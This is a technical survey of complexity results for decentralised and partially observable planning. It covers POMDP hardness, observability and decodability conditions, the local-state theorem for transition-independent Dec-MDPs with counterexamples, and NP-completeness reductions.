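Every joint history has its own entry, so the planner can again optimise each entry separately, but the number of entries is an obstacle. Two robots on the 3 × 3 grid have 25 joint actions and, if their position sensors are noisy, 81 joint observations, so each belief can have 2,025 successors. After four decisions there are up to 1.7 × 10¹³ histories.

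The problem is still in PSPACE. A program can explore the tree of histories one branch at a time, keeping only the current branch and a running total for each level in memory. The horizon is smaller than the number of states, so each branch fits in polynomial space, although exploring all the branches takes exponential time.

To prove that the problem is PSPACE-hard, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis started from logical formulas of the form "for every x₁ there is an x₂ such that for every x₃ there is an x₄ …", followed by a list of clauses. The process picks one clause at random, without revealing it to the agent, and then goes through the variables in order. Chance sets the "for every" variables, whose values the agent observes, and the agent's actions set the "there is" variables. The agent avoids a penalty if the assignment satisfies the picked clause. Since the agent never learns which clause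 that is, it can be sure of avoiding the penalty only if its choices satisfy every clause, whatever values chance sets. It can do this exactly when the formula is true. Its choice for x₄ may have to depend on x₁ and x₃, so its policy may need exponentially many entries.

Allowing a small error does not make planning easier in general. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, cite later proofs that approximating the optimal value to within a constant is still PSPACE-hard when the reward lies between 0 and 1. They also prove that even nearly optimal policies can lack a reasonably short description, unless several complexity classes above PSPACE coincide.

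### The number of agents

The running time for the multiagent MDP is polynomial in the size of its tables, but the tables grow exponentially with the number of agents. These figures show the growth for robots on a 3 × 3 grid with five actions each.

| Robots | Global states | Joint actions | Entries in the full transition table | Entries if each robot has its own table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81 | 25 | 164,025 | 810 |
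| 3 | 729 | 125 | 66,430,125 | 1,215 |
| 5 | 59,049 | 3,125 | about 10¹³ | 2,025 |
| 10 | 3,486,784,401 | 9,765,625 | about 10²⁶ | 4,050 |

Independent transitions make the problem's description short, as the last column shows, but dynamic programming still needs a value for every global state. For ten robots, that is about 3.5 billion values per step, each the maximum over almost ten million joint actions. The standard algorithm takes time exponential in the length of the short description.

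Under full observation, the value function generally does not split into a sum of small parts, even when the reward does. Scharpff, Roijers and colleagues explain why in *Solving Transition-Independent Multi-agent MDPs with Sparse Interactions* (2016). Suppose there are three agents, with one reward that links agents 1 and 2 and another that links agents 2 and 3. Under full observation, agent 2 can adapt its action to the state of agent 3, so how much agents 1 and 2 will earn together depends on the state of agent 3, although that agent has no part in their reward. If each agent acts only on its own local state, this dependence disappears. Some models with local observations therefore have value functions that split exactly, whereas the fully observed version, which is in an easier complexity class, does not.

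Scharpff and colleagues avoid the difficulty by instead splitting the total reward of a single completed run. This reward is always a sum of local terms, because it depends only on what each agent did and on the interactions that took place. For each agent, they build a graph of its possible local runs and the rewards along them. The graph distinguishes other agents' actions only where those actions change the reward. If each reward term involves at most two agents, the bound on the size of each graph does not depend on the number of agents.

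Their search algorithm, CoRe, uses the graphs to calculate the highest and lowest total reward that each agent can still collect, and adds these up to bound the value of a joint action. In their worked example, one joint action is worth between 13 and 16 and another exactly 12.5, so the search discards the second. Once a group of agents can no longer affect the others' rewards, CoRe plans for that group separately.

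CoRe was tested on road maintenance problems. Each agent has its own list of jobs, each job is done once and may overrun, and the agents pay a joint fine when simultaneous work on nearby roads disrupts traffic. With two to four agents and a 30-minute limit, CoRe failed on 3.4% of the instances that the previous best method solved, while that method failed on 63.9% of those that CoRe solved. In another test, each agent's first job interacted with those of at most three others. Earlier methods could handle up to five agents, whereas CoRe solved about a quarter of the ten-agent instances with a horizon of four. Exact planning can therefore handle more agents when interactions are sparse, but the worst case is still exponential in the number of agents.

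In the same study, Scharpff and colleagues measured what the team gains from seeing the whole state by computing the best global-state policy and the best decentralised policy for the same two-agent problems. In three sets of 1,000 random instances, with horizons of three, four and five, the two policies had equal value in about half the cases. In another 1,000 instances, designed to penalise poor coordination heavily, the decentralised policy was worth about 33% less on average and up to 75% less. Because these instances were deliberately difficult, the 33% average does not predict the loss in a typical maintenance problem. But the results show that when agents can observe one another, a decentralised policy can be much worse than a global-state policy, even if the agents' transitions are independent.

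### Hidden states with informative observations

The hardness proof for POMDPs uses a process that hides the decisive fact, the chosen clause, from start to finish. Golowich and colleagues asked what happens when every observation carries some information about the state. They call a POMDP γ-observable if, for any two beliefs b and b′,

‖Ob − Ob′‖₁ ≥ γ · ‖b − b′‖₁,

where Ob is the distribution of observations that belief b predicts and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences. Beliefs that differ must therefore lead to noticeably different observations. A sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise has γ = 1/2. The condition does not restrict the transitions at all.

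Under this condition, an agent that starts from a wrong belief and keeps updating it comes close to the correct belief after a fairly short time. The planner can therefore ignore all but the last few actions and observations and run the Bellman recursion over these short windows. To come within ε of the optimum, this takes time

T · (OA)^(C · log(ST/ε) / γ⁴),

where S, A and O now stand for the numbers of states, actions and observations, and C is a constant. Such a running time is called quasipolynomial. The exponent grows, but only like a logarithm, so the time lies between polynomial and exponential.

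The guarantee is asymptotic. In the proof by Golowich and colleagues, the error bound is multiplied by 1 − γ⁴/2⁴⁰ at each step. For γ = 1/2, it takes more than 10¹³ steps to fall by two thirds, so with any realistic horizon the proof's guarantee requires a window covering the entire history. Shorter windows may work well in practice, but the theorem does not show that they do.

*Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, November 2026) replaces observability with a weaker condition. A POMDP is ρ-decodable if some rule for guessing the state from the latest observation alone is right with probability at least ρ, whatever the true state is. Every γ-observable POMDP is γ²/9-decodable, but a decodable POMDP need not be γ-observable for any γ > 0. An example is the shared-history version of the meeting task on a 2 × 2 grid in which each robot senses only its column.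 Every pair of observations fits four of the 16 states, so a random guess among the four is right a quarter of the time and ρ = 1/4. The task is not γ-observable for any γ > 0, because two states that differ only in a robot's row produce the same observations. Decodability is also easier to check, because a linear programme finds the largest ρ in polynomial time, whereas finding the largest γ is NP-hard.

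The algorithm treats each observation as if a hidden coin with probability ρ/2 had decided whether it reveals the true state. The planner never learns how the coin fell, but over a window of

L = (2/ρ) · log(4T²/ε)

steps it can be nearly certain that at least one revelation occurred. If it knew when the latest one was, it could calculate the exact belief from the actions and observations since then. It therefore remembers the last L steps, together with a rounded probability distribution over how long ago the latest revelation happened, and runs dynamic programming over these summaries. Older events may still affect the belief, but only through that distribution. The running time is again quasipolynomial for any fixed ρ. OpenAI's ChatGPT suggested the main proof strategy for a related condition, and Dobson and colleagues extended it to decodable POMDPs.

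This is far from a practical planner, even for small problems. For example, suppose a single robot on the 3 × 3 grid has a sensor that reports its true cell half the time and a random cell otherwise, so the report is correct with probability 5/9. With a horizon of 1,000 and a permitted error of ε = 1, the window is 55 steps, and the bound on the number of possible windows exceeds 10¹⁴³.

The condition is harder to meet for teams because it has to hold for the joint observation. If n robots have independent sensors, each with decodability ρ, a guess at the global state is right only if it is right for every robot, so the team's decodability is ρⁿ. For ten robots with the sensor above, it is (5/9)¹⁰, or about 0.003, and the required window is roughly 200 times as long as for one robot. Sharing all observations turns the team into one decision-maker, but informative sensors do not remove the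 exponential growth with the number of agents.

### What the refuted hypothesis supported

Both quasipolynomial algorithms hold without unproved assumptions, but the matching lower bounds assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). Golowich and colleagues proved their bound under ETH, and Dobson and colleagues still stated it that way. Under the version of ETH that Golowich and colleagues used, no algorithm decides 3-SAT, the satisfiability of formulas with at most three variables per clause, in time 2^o(n), where n is the number of variables and o(n) is any exponent that grows more slowly than n. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released an algorithm that refutes this version, and Anthropic independently reported another later that month. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, notes that the algorithms also refute the original hypothesis.

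The lower bound comes from a POMDP that tests a formula repeatedly. In each trial the process picks a random clause, the agent sets all the variables in blocks, and the trial fails if the clause is not satisfied. Each observation reveals the whole state, including the clause, with probability γ and is random otherwise. In a small fraction of trials, the agent learns nothing about the clause while it sets the variables. If no assignment satisfies the formula, the agent fails each of these trials with probability at least 1/m, where m is the number of clauses. There are enough trials to make at least one failure likely, so the optimal value is at most 1/2 for an unsatisfiable formula, compared with 1 for a satisfiable one.

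All these trials make the POMDP large. If K is an upper limit on the numbers of states, actions, observations and steps, K is about n⁷ · e^(2√(γn)), so for fixed γ the number of variables n grows in proportion to (log K)². A planner with running time K^o(log K) would therefore decide 3-SAT in time 2^o(n). That would be impossible under the ETH, but 3-SAT algorithms this fast now exist, so the argument no longer rules out the planner. Nobody has found such a planner, and the 3-SAT algorithms don't provide one, because the reduction only turns fast planners into fast 3-SAT algorithms.

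Most of the bound still holds under an older assumption. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose a return to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which they prove equivalent to the statement that no algorithm decides 3-SAT in time 2^(n^(1−δ)) for any constant δ > 0. The new algorithms are consistent with this hypothesis. They take time 2^O(n · log log n / √(log n)), and the factor they save in the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of n. Under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, the construction of Golowich and colleagues still excludes planners with running time K^((log K)^(1−δ)). This includes polynomial-time planners, which would decide 3-SAT in time 2^O(√n). The hypothesis does not exclude planners that reduce the exponent log K by a factor smaller than any fixed power of log K, such as those with running time K^(log K / log log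 K), which the ETH excluded.

It would be hard to replace these hypotheses with P ≠ NP alone. If planning for fixed γ and ε were NP-hard, the quasipolynomial planner would solve every problem in NP in quasipolynomial time, which would contradict the Satisfiability Hypothesis.

Golowich and colleagues proved a second lower bound under a weaker condition, which requires any two individual states, but not any two beliefs, to produce clearly different observations. Assuming the ETH, planning under this condition takes more than 2^((SAOT/ε)^c) steps for some constant c > 0. The POMDP in this proof is only polynomially larger than the formula, so the same bound follows from the Satisfiability Hypothesis. P ≠ NP is enough to rule out a planner whose running time is polynomial in SAOT/ε.

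The P-, PSPACE- and NEXP-completeness results do not rely on the ETH, so its refutation does not affect them. The refutation also does not speed up planning in practice. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) uses a simplified cost model to estimate that algorithms of this type bring no gain on general 3-SAT formulas with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

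## The theorem that local states are enough when transitions are independent

An agent that sees neither the global state nor its teammates' observations generally has to remember everything it has observed itself. Goldman and Zilberstein proved an exception in 2004. If a Dec-MDP has independent transitions, independent observations, a known initial state and a finite horizon, it has an optimal joint policy in which each agent i follows a rule of the form

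δᵢ : Sᵢ × {1, …, T} → Aᵢ.

The agent needs only its current local state and the current step number. In the meeting task, a robot does not need to remember the route it took. Some optimal policies may still use memory, but memory never raises the optimal value.

### Why each agent knows its own local state

The definition of a Dec-MDP requires only that the agents' observations together determine the global state. A local-state policy also requires each agent to know its own local state. This follows from the two independence conditions, so it doesn't have to be assumed separately.

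Suppose agent 1 could receive the same observation o₁ in two different local states, s₁ and s₁*. Take any local state s₂ of agent 2 and any observation o₂ that agent 2 can receive there. s₂ can occur with either local state of agent 1 because the transitions are independent, and agent 2 can receive o₂ in both cases because the observations are independent. The pair (o₁, o₂) is therefore compatible with two global states, (s₁, s₂) and (s₁*, s₂). This contradicts joint full observability, so o₁ must determine s₁.

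Agent 2's observation contains no information about agent 1, so it cannot resolve an ambiguity in what agent 1 sees. Goldman and Zilberstein prove the result using general rules for conditional independence. Given both agents' observations and previous situations, the global state has probability 1. They factor this probability into one for each agent, and the product can only be 1 if both are 1.

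An agent's observation may contain more than its local state, such as sensor noise. Because the observations are independent, this noise is unrelated to the other agent, so the rest of the proof can treat an agent's history as the sequence of its local states.

### One agent's past says nothing about the other

In their updated proof of 2012, Dibangoye and colleagues fix an arbitrary own-history policy for agent 2 and look for agent 1's best response. The key step is that agent 1's history h₁ gives it no information about agent 2's history h₂. They omit the full proof of this step for lack of space, but a short induction supplies it. The claim is that, for any pair of own-history policies δ₁ and δ₂,

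Pr(h₁, h₂) = Pr(h₁) · Pr(h₂).

At the start only one pair of histories is possible, so the claim holds. Suppose it holds at some step, when the agents are in local states s₁ and s₂. One step later,

Pr(h₁s₁′, h₂s₂′) = [Pr(h₁) · P₁(s₁′ | s₁, δ₁(h₁))] · [Pr(h₂) · P₂(s₂′ | s₂, δ₂(h₂))].

The first bracket involves only agent 1 and the second only agent 2, so the claim also holds at the next step.

It follows that Pr(h₂ | h₁) = Pr(h₂), so agent 1 learns nothing about agent 2 by remembering its own past. Agent 1's policy does not appear in the second bracket, so agent 1 cannot influence what agent 2 experiences. For example, if robot 1 fails to move three times in a row, robot 2 is no more likely to be late.

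### An ordinary MDP with an averaged reward

The planner can now average over everything that agent 2 might be doing. Let r(s₁, s₂, a₁, a₂) be the expected reward of one step. Given agent 2's policy, the expected reward at step t for agent 1's action a₁ in local state s₁ is

r̄_t(s₁, a₁) = Σ_h₂ Pr(h₂) · r(s₁, s₂, a₁, δ₂(h₂)),

where the sum runs over agent 2's possible histories at that step and s₂ is the last local state in each. Agent 1's earlier local states do not appear. It therefore faces an ordinary MDP with states S₁, transitions P₁ and rewards r̄_t, and the Bellman recursion finds its best response:

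V_t(s₁) = max over a₁ of { r̄_t(s₁, a₁) + Σ_s₁′ P₁(s₁′ | s₁, a₁) · V_{t+1}(s₁′) }.

Suppose robot 2 starts in the north-west corner of the 3 × 3 grid and tries to move east at its first two decisions, and each move succeeds 80% of the time. After the second decision, it is in the north-east corner with probability 0.64, in the cell between the two corners with probability 0.32, and in its starting cell with probability 0.04. If robot 1 is directly south of the north-east corner at its second decision and tries to move north, the robots meet in that corner with probability 0.8 × 0.64 = 0.512. Even if robot 2's rule depended on its history in a far more complicated way, robot 1 would still need only nine probabilities per step for this reward, one for each cell robot 2 could be in.

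Sometimes an agent needs only a single probability about another agent's behaviour. In one example by Becker and colleagues, a rover earns 8 for collecting data at a site, but if two rovers do so, the team earns only 12, which is 4 less than the sum of the separate rewards, because some of the data is redundant. If the other rover visits the site at some point with probability 0.6, a rover should value its own visit at 8 − 0.6 × 4 = 5.6. It doesn't need to know when the other rover visits, because the joint reward does not depend on the timing of the visits.

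### Replacing the policies one at a time

The averaged MDP gives the best response to one fixed policy. The proof of the theorem starts with an optimal pair of own-history policies (δ₁, δ₂), which exists because there are finitely many deterministic policies.

1. Hold δ₂ fixed and replace δ₁ with a best response π₁ that uses only agent 1's local state and the time. The value does not fall, because no own-history policy does better against δ₂.
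2. Hold π₁ fixed and replace δ₂ with a best response π₂ that uses only agent 2's local state and the time. Again the value does not fall.

The pair (π₁, π₂) is at least as good as the optimal pair, so it is optimal too. With more agents, the same replacement works for each in turn.

Step 1 needs a best response to a partner that may use its whole history. Dibangoye and colleagues point out that Goldman and Zilberstein's 2004 proof covers only partners whose actions depend on the current state. That proof alone doesn't rule out that two agents could both gain by using their histories, where each benefits only because the other does the same. The updated proof covers this case by allowing the partner any policy.

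The original proof also contains a small slip. In updating agent 1's belief about the global state, it sets the probability of agent 1's new local state to one, on the grounds that agent 1 observes that state. But the probability in question is that of reaching the state, which is 0.8 for a successful move in the example above. Dividing by the correct value cancels agent 1's transition probability and leaves

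b_t(s₂′) = Σ_s₂ b_{t−1}(s₂) · P₂(s₂′ | s₂, π₂(s₂)),

where b_t is agent 1's belief about agent 2's local state. The corrected formula supports the theorem more directly, because it contains nothing that agent 1 has seen or done.

The replacement argument starts from an optimal joint policy, which the planner does not have, so it cannot serve as a planning method. Starting from an arbitrary pair of policies and alternating best responses can end in a poor plan. Suppose two agents each choose place A or B and receive a reward of 10 for meeting at A, 1 for meeting at B and nothing otherwise. If both choose B, neither can improve the result by changing its choice alone. Finding the best pair remains NP-complete, although each best response can be computed in polynomial time.

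Stronger assumptions about the reward make a guarantee possible. *Scalable Planning in Multi-Agent MDPs* (Sahabandu, Niu and colleagues, 2021) considers teams that maximise their average reward over an unlimited run. Each agent in turn solves an MDP whose reward is averaged over the others' long-run behaviour. If the transitions are independent and the reward has diminishing returns in the agents' actions (technically, it is monotone and submodular), any joint policy that no agent can improve alone earns at least half of the best possible average. The reward in the example with places A and B does not have diminishing returns, because going to A is worth more if the other agent goes there too.

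### What the planner has to track

The theorem also simplifies the planner's view of the past. Let σ_t be the pair of rules that the agents use at step t, and let σ_t(s) be the joint action that these rules produce in global state s. Dibangoye and colleagues prove that the state occupancy η_t, the probability distribution over global states at step t, is a sufficient statistic for choosing σ_t. The expected reward of the step is the average of r(s, σ_t(s)) under η_t, and the next occupancy is

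η_{t+1}(s′) = Σ_s η_t(s) · P(s′ | s, σ_t(s)).

The planner therefore does not need to know which earlier rules produced η_t. The agents receive finished tables, so only the planner computes or uses this distribution.

The planner controls a deterministic process, because a given occupancy and pair of rules always lead to the same next occupancy. For two robots on the 3 × 3 grid with a known start, the occupancy is a product of two distributions over nine cells, so 18 numbers describe it. But at each step after the first, the planner must choose an action for every cell for both robots at once, and there are 5¹⁸ (about 3.8 trillion) ways to do this.

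### Why the rule still needs the time

As with a single agent, the best action can depend on how many decisions remain. The time also belongs in a team's policy because the averaged reward r̄_t changes as the partner moves, even if the team's reward function never changes.

Suppose robot 2 patrols between cells A and B, switching cells at every step, while agent 1 controls a camera that can point at either cell. The team earns 1 for every step in which the camera points at the robot. The camera has only one local state. With a clock, agent 1 can follow the patrol and earn 10 over ten steps. Without one, the best it can do is point at a fixed cell or choose at random, which earns an expected 5. The clock would be just as useful if the patrol never ended.

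Sahabandu and colleagues use policies that don't depend on the time step, but they assume that the distribution of states settles over time whichever such policy the team follows, which isn't true of the patrol. Once the distribution settles, the partners' states have the same distribution at every step, so an agent's reward averaged over those states no longer changes.

A clock is a feature that both agents observe, but it does not undermine the proof. The planner knows in advance what the clock will show at each step, so an agent learns nothing new about its partner by reading it. Shared information that the planner cannot predict could undermine the proof.

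### Correlated starting states

The induction relies on the agents' histories being independent at the start. A known initial state guarantees this, but a random one may not. The following counterexample and the later one about the weather don't come from the published papers, but both are small enough to check by hand.

A fair coin flip determines whether both agents start in local state H or both start in local state T, and each agent sees its own state. After the first decision, agent 1 moves to a blank state whatever it does, while agent 2 stays where it is. At the second decision, the team earns a reward of 1 if agent 1 correctly names agent 2's state. Transitions and observations are independent, and the observations together determine the global state.

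If agent 1 remembers its starting state, it always gives the right answer and the team earns 1. A local-state policy must give the same answer in the blank state whichever way the coin fell, so it earns 1/2. The proof fails at the first step because both agents start in H with probability 1/2, while the product of their separate probabilities is 1/4.

The model of Dibangoye and colleagues allows any initial distribution over global states, so their theorem is slightly too general as stated. It holds if the agents' starting states are independent, because the induction then has a valid base case. Goldman and Zilberstein avoid the problem by fixing a single initial state. Adding an opening step that draws the two local states jointly would not solve it, because that step would violate independent transitions.

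The condition can fail in practice. Suppose two rovers leave the same lander, whose landing point was uncertain when the planner computed their policies. Each rover can infer from its own starting position roughly where the other started. After an hour of driving, its current position may be a much poorer guide to the other's starting position than the starting position it remembers.

### Random features that both agents observe

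Weather can create the same kind of dependence after the start. Suppose that two agents begin in known states and make three decisions:

| Decision | Shared weather feature | Agent 1's own part of the state | Agent 2's own part of the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not yet determined | Blank | Blank |
| 2 | Sun or rain, each with probability 1/2 | Blank | Blank |
| 3 | Over | Blank | "Sun" or "rain", copied from the weather |

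Both agents see the weather at the second decision. At the third, the team earns 1 if agent 1 names the weather recorded in agent 2's state. If agent 1 remembers the weather, the team always earns the reward. If agent 1 follows a local-state policy, the team earns 1/2 on average. Agent 1's local state includes the shared feature, but by then that feature has the value "over" whatever the weather was. Letting the policy also depend on the time does not help.

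In a more realistic version, the same rain slows two rovers. After the rain stops, a rover that remembers it can infer that its partner is probably behind schedule. The rover may not be able to infer this from its own current position and the current weather.

Shared randomness is harmless if it affects neither the transitions nor the reward. Goldman and Zilberstein note that the planner can then reformulate the problem so that the observations are independent. Acting on the shared randomness only randomises the joint policy, which cannot raise the best achievable value.

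The two 2004 papers, which share two authors, differ on random features that do matter. Goldman and Zilberstein exclude such features from their theorem and call the case an open problem. Becker and colleagues allow them in the component S₀, but cite the same theorem to justify policies of the form Sᵢ × S₀ → Aᵢ. The weather counterexample satisfies all their conditions on transitions and observations, and their joint reward structure can express its reward. The theorem therefore does not support their claim when S₀ is random.

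Their formula for the value of a joint policy has a related problem. It calculates the probability that two agents both complete their tasks by multiplying their separate probabilities. If two rovers each photograph a site exactly when the sun shines, and the chance of sun is 1/2, both photographs are taken with probability 1/2, but the formula gives 1/4. Neither problem affects the rover example in the same paper, where the only shared external feature is the time. But their argument that planning is in NP relies on short local-state policies, so it does not cover models with random shared features.

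No correction appears to have been published. In *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments*, Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling (2019) describe the class without external features and require that no path of dependence connect one agent's local state, actions or observations to another's, though they do not present this as a correction. Random weather that affects both agents would create such a path. Sahabandu and colleagues keep a random S₀ and policies that depend only on the current S₀ and local state. They do this to reduce the storage each agent needs, and do not claim that it matches the best policy with memory.

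### Remembering only what the agents share

The theorem can be corrected without requiring each agent to remember its whole history. The agents' separate histories are again independent given the full sequence of shared features, so agent 1 can forget its earlier local states as long as it remembers the earlier weather.

Mahajan (2011), in *Optimal decentralized control of coupled subsystems with control sharing*, proves a similar result for a different model. All agents see a shared state and, one step late, one another's actions, which may affect every agent's local state. Each agent needs only its current local state and the whole history of the shared state and the actions. The proof also fixes all policies but one, finds a best response and repeats the argument for each agent. By the same reasoning, in the model with external features S₀, where agents do not see one another's actions,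 each agent needs only its current local state and the history of S₀.

Mahajan requires the starting states to be independent only once the initial shared state is known. This allows them to depend on a coin toss that both agents see as a shared feature and remember. In the earlier counterexample, no shared feature recorded the coin toss.

Remembering the shared features takes much less space than a full history, but the table still grows exponentially. For a robot on the 3 × 3 grid that makes five decisions and sees sun or rain before each one after the first, the tables have these sizes:

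| What the robot's action depends on, besides the time | Entries |
|---|---|
| Current position and current weather | 73 |
| Current position and all weather so far | 271 |
| All positions and all weather so far | 111,151 |

The number of entries per step in the middle row doubles with each further decision, so the repaired theorem no longer guarantees a policy of polynomial size.

Mahajan then replaces the shared history with the current shared state and, for each agent, a probability distribution over its local states given that history. All agents can compute these distributions from the shared history and the agreed policies. In the weather example, the distribution for agent 2 would put probability 1 on "sun" or on "rain", which is exactly what agent 1 has to remember. This summary has a fixed number of components, but different shared histories can produce different probabilities, so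 the number of cases a policy must cover may still grow exponentially.

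## Proofs that planning over local states is NP-complete, with some polynomial cases

In a Dec-MDP with independent transitions, independent observations and a known starting state, the best local-state policies are as good as any policies with memory. A complete plan therefore fits into short tables, so deciding whether some plan reaches a given value is in NP. Goldman and Zilberstein conclude that this problem is NP-complete.

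### Guessing and checking short policies

A machine for the threshold question guesses a local-state policy for each agent, π₁ and π₂, and then computes what the pair is worth. Let p_t(s₁) be the probability that agent 1 is in local state s₁ at step t, and let q_t(s₂) be the same for agent 2. Starting from the known initial state, the machine carries both distributions forward one step at a time, as the planner does with the state occupancy. The agents' local states are independent, so the expected total reward is

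Σ_t Σ_(s₁, s₂) p_t(s₁) · q_t(s₂) · r(s₁, s₂, π₁(s₁, t), π₂(s₂, t)).

The machine answers "yes" if this sum is at least K. For the two robots on the 3 × 3 grid with five decisions, the guess has 74 entries, and the check adds up at most 243 terms per step.

Goldman and Zilberstein argue for membership in NP slightly differently. They fix one agent's policy and treat the other agent's problem as an MDP, which can be solved in polynomial time. They infer membership from this and from the fact that there are exponentially many policies to fix. The number of policies shows only that exhaustive search takes exponential time, but their argument also establishes what membership requires, which is that each candidate is short and quick to check. Their approach also halves the guess, because the machine can guess agent 1's policy alone and compute agent 2's best response with the Bellman recursion.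 Likewise, an exhaustive search in the grid example can try 5^37 policies for one robot instead of 5^74 pairs.

The policy tables have |Sᵢ| · T entries, so membership in NP again requires a limit on the horizon T. It is enough for T to be smaller than the number of states, or to be written in unary in the input, as a row of T marks.

If the horizon T can be any number written in binary, planning is hard even for one agent. In *On the Complexity of Value Iteration*, Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues (2018) proved that deciding whether a given first action is optimal in an ordinary MDP is then EXP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists. One obstacle is that values can take exponentially many bits to write down, for example if a value halves at every step. Adding a passive second agent turns any such MDP into a Dec-MDP with independent transitions, which is just as hard.

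### A team that decides once

Goldman and Zilberstein's lower bound relies on a result about teams that make a single decision. Two agents each observe something and choose an action without communicating. A table lists the acceptable pairs of actions for every pair of observations. The question is whether the agents can agree on rules that always produce an acceptable pair. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1982) proved in *On the Complexity of Designing Distributed Protocols* that this problem is NP-complete if one agent has at least two possible actions and the other at least three.

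A reduction from 3-SAT shows why planning over local states is NP-hard. Agent 1 observes a variable of the formula and answers "true" or "false". Agent 2 observes a clause and names one of its three literals (variables or negated variables) as true. The answers are unacceptable only if agent 2 names a literal that is false under agent 1's answer.

For the clauses "p or q or r" and "not p or not q or r", agent 1 can answer "true" for q and "false" for p and r, while agent 2 names "q" in the first clause and "not p" in the second. The team then succeeds for all six pairs of a variable and a clause. If agent 2 instead named "r" in the second clause, the team would fail whenever that clause was paired with the variable r.

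Agent 1's rule assigns a truth value to each variable, and agent 2's rule picks a literal in each clause. If no pair of observations can produce a contradiction, every picked literal is true, so the assignment satisfies the formula. Conversely, if a satisfying assignment exists, agent 1 can follow it and agent 2 can pick a true literal in each clause.

In the published reduction, which is longer, agent 2 answers questions about pairs of variables, such as whether a and b are both false. The clause "a or b or c" then becomes the rule that agent 1 must answer "true" for c if agent 2 answers "both false" for a and b. Other rules force agent 2's answers about pairs to agree with agent 1's answers about single variables.

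To turn the team problem into a Dec-MDP, let both agents start in a blank local state. Whatever they do at the first decision, agent 1 moves to a randomly chosen variable and agent 2 to a randomly chosen clause. At the second decision they give their answers, and the team receives −1 if these are unacceptable and 0 otherwise. The threshold is K = 0. The two draws are independent, so the transitions are too. In *Intractable Problems in Control Theory* (1986), by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, all pairs of observations are equally likely, so the draws are independent there too. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also point out that a single stage of decentralised control of a Markov chain already contains the team problem.

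This Dec-MDP has only two decisions, and the first has no effect. A formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses gives one agent 101 local states and the other 401. Planning is hard because each answer has to suit many partner states that the agent cannot see. Memory is not the cause, since the agents' histories contain nothing useful beyond their current local states when they answer. If both agents saw the variable and the clause, they would always succeed, even if the formula were unsatisfiable.

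The problem can remain NP-complete even when few of the partner's states are relevant to an agent's choice. In *On the Complexity of Decentralized Decision Making and Detection Problems*, Tsitsiklis and Athans (1985) counted how many partner observations restrict an agent's choice for each of its own observations. The problem is NP-complete when this number is at most three for an agent with three actions and at most two for a partner with two actions. When it is at most two for both agents, the restrictions link the observations into chains and cycles, and dynamic programming along these solves the problem in polynomial time.

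Tsitsiklis and Athans attribute the difficulty to pairs of decision rules that are best responses to each other but not optimal for the team. They write that discrete problems have no simple criterion for whether such a pair is optimal. In the classical team problem with quadratic costs, Radner's theorem guarantees that any such pair is optimal, because the problem is convex. Since planning over local states is NP-complete, exact methods such as the coverage set algorithm of Becker and colleagues cannot solve every problem in this class in polynomial time unless P = NP.

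### Two private bits

An example with one bit per agent shows what a team can lose by acting on local states. Each agent observes a private fair bit, x₁ or x₂, and chooses an action, a₁ or a₂, which is also 0 or 1. The team succeeds if

a₁ ⊕ a₂ = x₁ ∧ x₂.

The left side, the XOR of the actions, is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The right side, the AND of the bits, is 1 if both bits are 1. The agents should therefore choose different actions if both bits are 1, and equal actions otherwise.

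Each agent has four deterministic rules: always choose 0, always choose 1, copy its bit, or flip it. The table gives the probability of success for each of the 16 joint policies.

| Agent 1 \ Agent 2 | Always 0 | Always 1 | Copy | Flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Always 1 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Copy | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Flip | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |

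If both agents always choose 0, for example, they fail only when both bits are 1. No policy does better, for a reason that does not require checking all 16. Success for every pair of bits would mean satisfying four conditions:

- a₁(0) ⊕ a₂(0) = 0
- a₁(0) ⊕ a₂(1) = 0
- a₁(1) ⊕ a₂(0) = 0
- a₁(1) ⊕ a₂(1) = 1

Each of the four choices appears twice on the left, so the XOR of all the left sides is 0. The XOR of the right sides is 1. Every joint policy therefore violates an odd number of conditions, either one or three.

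Agents that see both bits always succeed. Agent 1 plays x₁ ∧ x₂ and agent 2 plays 0.

Physicists know this problem as the CHSH game. *Consequences and Limits of Nonlocal Strategies* (Cleve, Høyer and colleagues, 2010) gives the same maximum of 3/4 for ordinary strategies, and about 0.85 for agents that share entangled quantum particles. Dec-MDP policies do not include shared entanglement.

### Guaranteed fractions of the optimum

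When each of the two agents has only two actions, a planner can quickly determine whether they can guarantee success. Every restriction then involves two yes-or-no choices, so the team problem becomes a formula with two variables per clause. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis note that such a formula can be checked for satisfiability in linear time.

Finding the highest probability of success is harder. Tsitsiklis and Athans proved this NP-hard even when each agent has only two actions, by a reduction from the problem of satisfying as many two-variable clauses as possible. The pairs of observations in their construction have unequal probabilities, so the agents' local states would not be independent. The result still carries over to Dec-MDPs with independent transitions, because drawing the observations independently and uniformly, and multiplying the reward for each pair by a weight proportional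 to its original probability, leaves the expected reward of every joint policy unchanged.

With the same weighting, results about approximation also apply to planning. An XOR game generalises the two-bit example by specifying, for each pair of observations, whether the actions should be equal or different. *XOR Games at Full Tilt* (Cleve, Culf and Taller, 2026) cites Håstad's result that it is NP-complete to distinguish games with a best success probability of about 3/4 from those with about 11/16. A polynomial-time planner that always achieved more than 11/12 of the optimal value could tell them apart, so it can exist only if P = NP.

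With more actions, the guarantee can fall below any fixed fraction of the optimum. *Generalized XOR non-locality games with graph description on a square lattice* (2019) cites proofs that, for every δ > 0, it is NP-hard, given enough actions, to distinguish games in which the agents can satisfy all conditions from games in which they can satisfy at most a fraction δ of them. Sahabandu and colleagues can still guarantee half the optimum because they require the reward to have diminishing returns.

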